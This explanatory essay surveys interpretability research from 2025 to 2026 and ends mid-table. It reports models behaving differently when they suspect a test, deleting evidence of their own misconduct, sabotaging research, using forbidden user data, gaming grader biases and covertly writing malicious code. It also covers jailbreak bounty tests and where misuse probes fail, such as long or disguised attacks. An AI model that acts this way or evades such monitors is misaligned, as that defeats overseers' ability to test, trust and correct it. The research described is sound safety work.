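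This is a good but incomplete answer to the claim that tasks and understanding are opposed. A task measures understanding only if people can't do well at it without understanding, and such tasks are hard to design. In the hidden-goal exercise, some solutions amounted to an elaborate search of the training data, which contained suspicious documents. The team acknowledges this and doubts that such a search would work on a real case. It also thinks that most of interpretability's current contributions to safety are methods, not explanations. So for most projects, the comparison with black-box baselines and the pressure that the essay describes still apply.

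Method minimalism adds to that pressure. If researchers stop at the first method that works, they will learn about a model's internals only when simpler methods fail. That is right for a developer with an urgent problem, but less clearly right for a field that may need better white-box tools later, when reading a model's reasoning no longer works. The team doesn't want everyone to adopt its approach, which is a partial safeguard. Its members disagree about how much basic science to do, but they agree that curiosity alone should drive some part of the field.

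### Why the team still releases SAEs

On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after its essay, the team published a collection of SAEs called *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). It covers every size of Gemma 3, Google DeepMind's family of open models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To produce it, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. The company believes it is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. The collection also contains transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a component's output from its input, so they describe a step of the computation as well as its result.

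The announcement on the company's website is more optimistic than the team's essay. It compares the collection to a microscope that lets researchers see what models are "thinking about", and suggests that it could help them trace risks across a model's entire "brain". It also claims that Matryoshka training fixes some flaws in the earlier SAEs, but the previous tests of Matryoshka SAEs give little reason to expect a large improvement in practice.

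The team was more restrained when it wrote for other researchers. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it repeated that it had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs, and said it still hoped the collection would be useful to the community. The release fits the team's position since March, which was to use SAEs where they help without making their improvement a central research goal. It also spares anyone studying a Gemma 3 model the cost of training SAEs, which is one of the main practical objections to them. Researchers can compare a ready-made SAE with a linear probe and a change of prompt in an afternoon.

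## Who still aims at complete understanding of models, and why?

Google DeepMind's team gave up complete reverse engineering as its goal. Other groups also moved beyond SAEs but kept much of that goal. The clearest example is Leo Gao of OpenAI, who in 2024 led the experiment that replaced part of GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million latents. By November 2025, he and his colleagues had a way to reverse engineer a network without a dictionary.

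| Group | Method around 2024 | Newer method | Goal now |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Gao's team) | SAEs | Training models that have very few connections | Complete reverse engineering |
| Researchers at Apollo Research, later at Goodfire | SAEs | Splitting a model's weights into simple parts | Understanding networks well enough to design them |
| Anthropic | SAEs | Tracing how latents affect each other | Reliable detection of most problems by 2027 |
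| Google DeepMind | SAEs | The simplest method that works | Progress on concrete safety tasks |

### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

A neuron in an ordinary language model connects to thousands of others, which makes its role hard to work out. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes training models with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. Such a model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons, so individual neurons should be easier to understand.

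Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and looked for the smallest circuit (set of connected parts) that could do each one. To find it, they trained a mask that switched parts of the model on or off, with a penalty for every part left on. Parts switched off were fixed at their average value over the training data. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent on a typical example.

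In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer computes a "quote detector", which is positive for both kinds of mark, and a "quote type", which is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The whole circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections.

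Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits were sufficient by freezing everything else in the model, and the model could still do the tasks. To test whether the circuits were necessary, they froze only the circuits, and performance became much worse.

In a harder test, researchers used their understanding of the circuit for closing nested lists to predict a mistake. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. With invented figures, two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 200 tokens they give only 0.01. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. When the researchers tried long lists, the full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

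### What a readable model costs

The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted text equally well. Making a model of fixed size sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

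Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. OpenAI calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and says large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

In the forum post on *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the team says its main hope is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. Researchers could use such a model to develop a general theory of how these systems work, without anyone having to use it as a product. The theory would help with frontier models only if sparse and dense models work in similar ways. The mistake that both kinds make on long lists is weak evidence that they do.

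OpenAI also wants to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models. As a first step, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", simple functions that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's activations for quote type and used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. A similar experiment on the punctuation at the end of a line of code had a weaker effect.

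### Does the model use the circuits?

A small circuit can do a task without being the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits on most tasks, but also showed that the pruning step can produce misleading circuits.

One of the tasks was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the answer is "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders. In those sentences, a circuit can find the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Many of the searches found circuits that used the second rule, which always fails when both names have the same gender. The original model got 81 per cent of same-gender sentences right, so these circuits, though simple and accurate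 on the task, described a method that the model was not using.

Drori even found a circuit for the nonsense task of answering "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. It needed about 30 parts and was right more than 95 per cent of the time.

Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. The experiments also set unused parts to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their averages, which Drori thinks might have given more faithful circuits. OpenAI's bracket circuit is more convincing than most because it correctly predicted an unexpected mistake by the full model.

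In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how much of a sparse model people can explain without first choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time, and a language model wrote a short rule for when that weight matters. A rule counted as good if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 per cent.

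About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model reliably passed, as did about 10 per cent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. Sparse training clearly helps, but even in OpenAI's model, which was built to be understood, about 85 per cent of the nonzero weights have no reliable short description. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

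### Gao's argument for ambition

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, Gao gives reasons for still aiming at complete understanding, which he presents as his own rather than OpenAI's. He compares most current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, because each experiment gives only a little information and the overall picture can be wrong. He compares full understanding to using a proper debugger. He thinks full understanding matters most when a model's behaviour fits several explanations, including that the model is scheming.

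He also expects the first AGI to look very different from current models. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. Knowledge of the mechanism might carry over to new systems, or at least help developers foresee when the method will fail.

Google DeepMind's team argued that researchers need practical tasks to know whether they are making progress. Gao replies that ambitious work has its own good measures of progress. For example, researchers can replace a model's activations with the values their explanation predicts and see whether the model still works. He says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone has thought of, so there is plenty of room to improve.

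But a test that every method fails can't show which one is closest to succeeding. Researchers have to use weaker tests in the meantime, and Drori's experiments show that these can give the wrong circuits high scores. Gao recognises part of this problem. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour, because a new result judged by a stricter test may look no more impressive than an old one.

As evidence of progress, Gao cites a well-known 2022 circuit with more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. His team now explains behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He admits that the two results are harder to compare because the 2022 researchers studied an existing model, while his team trained a new one to be easy to explain.

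Like Hendrycks and Hiscott, one commenter doubted that a person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even a perfect answer to a single question would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could change the answer. The commenter asked why the work shouldn't be called pragmatic if researchers settle for answers that are only much more reliable than today's. This is a good objection to literally complete understanding, though the commenter liked most of the research Gao was defending.

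Another commenter argued that pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less than a deeper understanding of models could. Developers who find a warning signal inside a model will be tempted to train the model until the signal disappears, and the model may learn to hide it. With a deeper understanding, they might find and fix the cause. On this view, a research programme is promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort and a lot of help from AI. This standard is very different from Google DeepMind's two-week check, which explains why people can agree about the present results and still disagree about what to do next.

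### Anthropic's goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He wants a check-up that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, the weaknesses that let users bypass its safety training, and much else. Developers would scan a model, treat the problems and scan it again.

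This is less than complete reverse engineering, since a doctor can read a scan without knowing what every cell does. It combines the earlier claims about discovery and detection. A scan that finds most problems could still miss the one that matters, so it would not give the guarantee that enumerative safety was meant to provide.

Amodei thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, but he bet on having a true MRI for AI within five to ten years. He described this as a race and suggested that American export controls on chips could give interpretability another year or two to catch up. He also said that Anthropic planned to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage in industries where customers need explanations for decisions.

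His optimism came largely from circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in 2025. Researchers train cross-layer transcoders, whose latents stand in for parts of the model's computation and can affect several later layers. For a single prompt, they calculate how strongly each active latent contributes to later ones and to the output. These contributions form an attribution graph. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". Researchers also used the method to show that Claude plans its rhymes when it writes poetry.

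Circuit tracing works on commercial models, but it explains only part of what they do. Amodei wrote in his essay that researchers had so far found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that he expected a model to contain millions. Gao and colleagues note that the original method doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and that the general connections between latents are noisy, so researchers have to build a new graph for each prompt. Gao regards circuit tracing as ambitious interpretability that gives up some rigour to work on larger models.

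Complete understanding may not need learned dictionaries. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with ordinary MLP neurons as with SAE latents. They built a circuit-tracing method on those neurons. Arora and Wu had both worked on AxBench, where SAEs performed badly at steering, and they too changed their method but kept looking for circuits.

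### Taking the weights apart

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability methods, has pointed out that SAEs and transcoders learn from activations and leave the weights unexplained. Several researchers have therefore tried to decompose the weights themselves.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research introduced the idea of splitting a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, so that each input needs as few components as possible and each component is as simple as possible. Five months later, at Goodfire, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced the method in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, acknowledging that it took too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical.

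The newest version is in Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It writes each weight matrix *W* as a sum of very simple matrices plus a small remainder Δ:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each piece responds to one direction in the incoming activations, $v_c$, and writes to one direction in the output, $u_c$. A second network estimates each piece's importance for the current token as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The researchers then multiply each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, so a piece with importance 1 has to stay, while one with importance 0 can stay, shrink or disappear. The model's output should not change much whichever values of $m_c$ they choose.

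They look for the choices that do the most damage and train the decomposition to withstand them. This deals with a fault in simpler pruning methods. Suppose one piece adds 3 to the score for "her" and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would appear unimportant in a simple test. Removing only one changes the score by 3, which the search for damaging choices will detect. Such cancellation may also explain some of Drori's misleading circuits.

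Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 pieces in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. The table shows how well the model predicted text using different sets of pieces, without the remainder. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it predicted equally well.

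| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important pieces only, depending on the cut-off | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8 to 12% |

The last row matters most for complete understanding because it covers only the pieces that an explanation would include. The loss looks close to the original, but the difference is equivalent to losing about nine-tenths of the training. Gao's GPT-4 experiment lost a similar share by replacing a single layer, whereas this decomposition covers all 24 matrices in the model's layers. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that comparisons between such different models are rough.

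The decomposition also withstands a short search for damaging choices much better than a long one. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence between its output and the original was 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. After 160 steps, it was 25. The researchers don't think a good decomposition must survive every possible attack, but this one is far from doing so. The decomposition needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy when each method used its usual training objective, but it no longer had a clear lead when the researchers matched the objectives.

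The best evidence that the pieces are real comes from editing one by hand. The researchers found a piece that responds to the eyes of emoticons such as ":(" and rewrote it without further training, so that the model predicted a shocked face, ":o", after any pair of eyes. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* reports that the side effects were about as small as those of fine-tuning, although fine-tuning performed better overall.

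In the forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers called their approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. Goodfire is more cautious in its summary and expects the technique to need more work first. A commenter asked whether it would find the most dangerous mechanisms. The method favours pieces that matter on few tokens, but a model constantly trying to deceive its developers might use the relevant mechanism on many. Nobody has tested this, and a model with 67 million parameters is probably too small for a realistic test.

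### Goodfire's case

*On Optimism for Interpretability*, by Goodfire's chief executive Eric Ho, argues that AI developers should be able to debug and edit models as engineers debug and edit software. Goodfire's business depends on this being possible, so it benefits if investors and customers share Ho's optimism. His arguments are still worth considering, and some are good.

Ho points out that researchers can record every activation in a network and repeat any experiment, which biologists can't do with a living cell. He also expects automated methods to improve with more compute. He notes that the field is tiny, and his best guess in 2025 was that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time. On this argument, slow progress so far is weak evidence of what a larger field could do.

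Ho's other main argument is that networks contain a lot of structure that people can understand. Goodfire found that the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, reveal a species' place on the tree of life, though biologists already had the tree to compare them with. Ho also cites the concepts that SAEs find in language models, but that evidence is weaker now that Korznikov and colleagues have shown how well partly random dictionaries score. Perfect access to a network doesn't guarantee a short explanation of it, and Ho accepts that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will eventually be able to explain.

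### Can anyone plan a breakthrough?

Replying to Google DeepMind's essay, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argued more generally that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton, for example, could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had worked out the theory. Ngo expects that researchers who choose only projects with a clear theory of change and results within ten years will avoid the open-ended work that produces such discoveries.

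Ngo's historical examples are a biased sample, because we remember Newton and forget the people whose curiosity led nowhere. They show that a breakthrough doesn't need a plan, but not how often unplanned research produces one, which someone choosing a project needs to know.

Ngo's argument also supports curiosity-driven research more than complete reverse engineering. Gao's work also follows a plan, though a longer one, with a theory of how it will pay off, a sequence of increasingly large models to explain, and measures of progress. A researcher persuaded by Ngo might instead study how networks learn, or something that has no name yet, rather than try to account for every weight.

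The record of SAEs doesn't settle the matter. Google DeepMind's 2024 work on reconstruction scores wasn't aimed at a practical task, but it wasn't driven by open-ended curiosity either. When another commenter objected that curiosity had also driven the development of dangerous AI, Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, and that deep learning researchers set that aside to pursue more measurable results. He could argue that much SAE research also put measurable results ahead of understanding.

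Google DeepMind's team anticipated the objection and granted that it might be right. The team thinks some of the field should do undirected science, but that too much of it already does, because researchers enjoy it. It also thinks the hard part is recognising which ideas are great, since researchers can waste years on a bad one. It intends the two-week limit as a point to decide whether to continue, and would allow longer for work such as designing new architectures.

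This is a reasonable answer to Ngo, because a field can need undirected research and still have too much of it. But the team doesn't count how many researchers do each kind of work or estimate what share each kind should have. If Ho's guess is roughly right, the dispute concerns fewer than 150 people, so the field could go from too much ambitious research to too little if a few dozen of them changed direction.

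## What has interpretability contributed to safety work since 2025?

Since 2025, AI companies have used interpretability to check new models before release, trace the causes of odd behaviour and catch dangerous requests. How much each use contributed to safety depends partly on whether the findings changed what the company did and whether a black-box method would have worked as well.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests

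The best-known case is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model's safety report, describes 100 invented scenarios in which the model works on its own inside a company and gets a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, took the bad action about 11 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, but it wrote in more than 80 per cent of its answers that the scenario looked like a test.

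Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes a good score hard to interpret. Anthropic had noticed that models rarely act harmfully after writing that they are in a test, so they might behave worse when a situation seems real. Dropping the answers that mention a test would solve the problem only if evaluation awareness always appeared in the model's text. Anthropic therefore looked for signs of it in the activations.

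The researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On the misalignment tests, latents for fake, fictional or machine-generated text were among those whose activity grew most. For the 100 scenarios, they measured activity on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about tests could not have caused the growth.

They then steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent this awareness. Ten were SAE latents, and the other four were differences between the activations on two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". In the 100 scenarios, steering away from any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. The effect on its behaviour varied by direction and test.

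| Test | Answers that mention a test | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, with steering | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% at most | About 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | No figure |

The 8 to 9 per cent comes from the most effective directions. Most of the others gave between 1 and 5 per cent, or nothing, so the figure is not the model's true rate of misbehaviour, which nobody knows. Even the highest figure was below Claude Sonnet 4's, and Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only part of the new model's improvement.

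### Did steering remove only the awareness of tests?

A direction can carry more than its label suggests. Suppose that one of the 14 directions is really the sum of a direction for recognising tests and another for behaving ethically:

$$v = v_{test} + v_{ethics}$$

Subtracting $\alpha v$ from the activations then also subtracts $\alpha v_{ethics}$, so the model would misbehave more often even if recognising a test had no influence on its behaviour. Anthropic raised this possibility and could not rule it out, but thought it unlikely because the prompt pairs mention neither good nor bad behaviour and the texts that activate the SAE latents don't seem to be about ethics.

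One latent gives some reason for doubt, because suppressing it might make the model worse at recognising both tests and wrongdoing. Anthropic labelled it "fake or suspicious content", it raises the probability of the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and several of the scenarios involve a fraud or a cover-up. It was also one of the two directions that caused several kinds of bad behaviour when Anthropic repeated the experiment in longer conversations run by an automated auditor. In one of those conversations, though, the steered model used forbidden user data while writing that this broke the rules, so it still recognised the wrongdoing.

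Strong steering in any direction might also damage a model's judgement, so Anthropic steered along ten random SAE latents at the same strength and saw no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that steering strength alone does not explain the effect of the chosen latents. The evidence is weaker for the prompt pairs, because Anthropic did not scale those directions to the same length. In one published example of steering with a prompt pair, the model deleted incriminating files without any of the reasoning that usually comes before such an act. Anthropic suggests that steering may have degraded its reasoning somewhat.

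Anthropic also ran an experiment without steering. It collected 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model and checked whether the latents' activity predicted which answers were misaligned. The activity weakly predicted misalignment among the answers that didn't mention a test. The latents seem to influence the model's ordinary behaviour but explain only a small part of it.

A better check would use a model known to behave differently in tests than elsewhere. Tim Hua, who has also summarised Anthropic's experiment, has worked on a similar project with models deliberately trained to do this.

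### What the audit changed

Google DeepMind's team later pointed out that SAEs did not beat plain steering in this case. In the longer conversations, the two directions with the broadest effects came from one SAE latent and one prompt pair. The SAE was more useful at the start, when it identified what had grown during training without anyone having to name it first. But the model had also written about tests more and more often during training, so Anthropic already had good reason to suspect the problem.

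Others reached the same suspicion from the model's outputs. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception, could not rule out that its low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". Anthropic also used a method that needs only the scores two models give to each possible next token. It exaggerates the differences between them:

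$$s_{amplified} = s_{new} + \alpha\,(s_{new} - s_{old})$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the amplified version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests more often, and often earlier in its answer. These methods could show that the model had this awareness but not how it would act without it, and steering added that information. The main black-box alternative to steering is a more realistic test, which Anthropic agrees it also needs. Steering would be unnecessary if no model could distinguish the test from real use, but such tests are hard to build.

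Anthropic released the model, described it as very likely one of the most trustworthy so far, and recommended that such audits become a standard part of pre-release testing. The audit seems to have affected Anthropic's trust in the model's scores more than its decisions about the model.

A clearer change of decision came later, with Claude Haiku 4.5, and it was based on the model's outputs. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a passage from the model's system card in which Anthropic declines to report full results from a set of misalignment tests. The model had often written that it was being tested, and Anthropic assumed that it had also recognised the other tests without saying so, because they were all variants of the same three scenarios.

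### Searching for a hidden goal

The organisers of the hidden-goal exercise, which Marks and colleagues published in 2025, knew the right answer because they had planted the goal themselves, whereas nobody knew the right answer in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit. SAEs could help to extract the planted goal, but a semantic search of the training data also did well, and Marks counted that search against interpretability as a whole. Semantic search finds documents by their meaning instead of their exact words and doesn't need the model's activations.

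How much this counts against SAEs depends on who is doing the audit. The company that trained the model has the training data and should probably search it first, but an outside auditor may not have access to it. A search would also be much less useful if the model had learned its goal from rewards in training and no document described that goal.

The exercise used a model built for the purpose, so no product decision depended on it. But researchers can reuse the model to compare methods, as Anthropic did in 2026 with a tool that describes activations in words.

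### Tools that describe activations in words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers, acknowledges that tools such as SAEs "don't speak for themselves". Several groups have therefore trained language models to turn activations into sentences.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. To train it, researchers need questions with known answers. They might take the activations from a conversation that began with a particular instruction and ask what the instruction was. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the technical paper on Anthropic's tool, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out that this limits the training to facts researchers can already establish. Researchers can't establish what a model suspects but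 does not write, so they have to hope that an oracle trained on easier questions will also answer questions about those suspicions correctly.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both made from the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that description and reconstructs the original activation as closely as it can. Training minimises the reconstruction error, as it does for a sparse autoencoder, but the activation is encoded as text instead of a list of feature strengths. The trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy.

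As with SAEs, accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that the explanation is correct. The loss does not require the explanation to be true, or even readable, and the two models could in principle develop a code that only they can interpret. To discourage this, the researchers first train both models on ordinary summaries of text, then penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from what it learned.

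The descriptions are readable as a result, but some of their content is made up. For example, the verbaliser's description of a text about a historical dynasty may include the false claim that the text mentions a particular king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description's theme is usually right even when its details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs on several neighbouring tokens. Auditors most want to rely on claims about the model's unstated suspicions, but errors in these are much harder to catch than errors about the text, which a reader can easily spot.

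### Checking the descriptions

The researchers therefore tested the descriptions in other ways, including with a rhyme about a man who sees a carrot and grabs it. The description of an activation at the end of the first line suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. The description had evidently captured something the model was using, though not precisely enough for reliable control.

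Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 provided a more practical case. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from subtle cues in the prompt that the user's first language was not English. One of these prompts mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led them to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

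Here interpretability led a developer to a specific defect that it could repair, which is more than the steering experiment achieved. It is less clear that interpretability was necessary, since someone who noticed the model answering English prompts in Russian might well have thought to search the training data for similar examples.

The descriptions also mentioned tests that Claude Opus 4.6 had not mentioned in its answers. Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. The descriptions mentioned tests more often for test transcripts than for real users' conversations, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

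These results are consistent with the tool detecting the model's own suspicions. But the verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it might have inferred from the content of an activation that the scenario was artificial, even if the model under study had not. Steering with an edited description, as in the rhyme example, would be a better test because it can show whether the supposed suspicion affects what the model does.

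The strongest evidence for natural language autoencoders as an auditing method comes from the model that Marks and colleagues had built, this time with AI agents as the investigators. Agents with an autoencoder were better than the baselines at finding the root cause of the model's misalignment. They could succeed without the model's training data, which the autoencoder had not seen either, so semantic search cannot explain the result. However, the test covered only one model with one deliberately planted fault.

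### Words that a model is disposed to say

The Jacobian lens leaves less room for invented details because no second model writes the explanation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, introduces the lens as a way to find which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

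The researchers calculate how a small change to the activation at one layer would change the activations at the final layer. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives a matrix *J* for each layer. To read an activation *h*, they compute

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J\,h))$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token. The result is a ranked list of tokens. Because *J* is an average over many contexts, the list can include words that the model is disposed to say in such a state but doesn't say in this answer.

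In misalignment tests, the lists sometimes contained "fake" and "fictional". Removing the corresponding directions could make the model behave maliciously when it had not done so before. Gurnee and colleagues examined two models trained to misbehave. One had learned to behave in ways that the biased models grading it scored highly, and its lists contained "reward" and "bias". The other was disposed to write malicious code, and its lists contained "secretly" and "trick". A monitor that only reads outputs could miss such signs, although in these cases the researchers already knew what was wrong with the models.

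The finding about tests supports the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit with a different tool, but it has a similar weakness. The researchers also suppressed the entire J-space, the paper's name for the activations that can be built from a few of the lens's directions. The model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's summary describes it as interacting normally without its "higher-order cognitive functions". Removing the directions for "fake" and "fictional" is a far smaller intervention, but fluent answers are evidently not enough to show that steering has left a model's judgement intact.

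The basic form of the lens is also limited to concepts that fit into a single token, so it might miss a plan that takes several words to express. Its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the model. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent write-up, reproduces a small example on an open model. This is useful evidence that the method works outside Anthropic, but it doesn't test the safety findings.

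Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to devise a training method. If a model's silent reasoning depends on what it might say later, changing what it would say should change how it reasons. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the same situations without interruption, although they had not trained this directly. After training, words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared in the J-space, and removing them largely reversed the improvement.

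This is the closest example here to what supporters of basic science had hoped for, because an idea about how models work led to a new way of changing them. The training needs no access to activations, so someone could have found the method by trial and error. But without the theory, they would have had little reason to expect it to work.

### Probes that watch for misuse

Probes have had a more direct effect on products. AI companies want to stop people from using their models to plan cyberattacks or make biological weapons. They can have a second language model read every conversation, but this is expensive. A probe checks for misuse using activations the first model has already computed, so it costs almost nothing extra.

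Anthropic's earlier defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, used only text classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, reports that these added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system in which a linear probe checks every exchange first. If the probe's score is high enough, a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange as well, and the system combines the two scores:

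$$z = 0.55\,z_{probe} + 0.45\,z_{classifier}$$

The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and one later turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards uncertainty throughout the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and give the average $\bar{z}_t$ at each position *t* a weight proportional to $\exp(\bar{z}_t)$. If an exchange had only two positions, with scores of −2 and 3, the second would get more than 99 per cent of the weight. The probe can then score the harmless beginning as harmless without much penalty.

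To test the defences, Anthropic offered people rewards for extracting detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions.

| Defence | Cost relative to older system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate checks on prompt and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
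| One text classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The system with a probe costs about an eighth as much as the best alternative without one. For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran it on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment that only recorded what the system would have done. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of the traffic on for further checking, and the whole system would have refused one request in 2,000.

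The improvement in security is much less certain. With one success in 198,000 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from almost zero to about 28 per million, which includes the older system's rate of about 19 per million. The system with a probe also refused slightly more traffic than either of the other two new designs.

A black-box method could therefore do this job, using about eight times as much compute. But the activations also seem to provide information that the text classifiers fail to use. On a fixed set of about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, the probe's ranking differed more from a text classifier's than two text classifiers' rankings differed from each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers.

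### Where the probes fail

Google DeepMind had a harder problem detecting cyberattack requests, because a programmer checking their own code for weaknesses may ask the same questions as an attacker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with language models that read the prompts.

A linear probe failed badly on long prompts. It averages its scores over all tokens, so a harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes only 1/9,000 of the average. The researchers' preferred probe takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. It is also a small neural network, so it can learn more complicated patterns than a linear probe.

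| Detector | Overall weighted error | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary coding requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, simple average | 6.18% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 1.05% |
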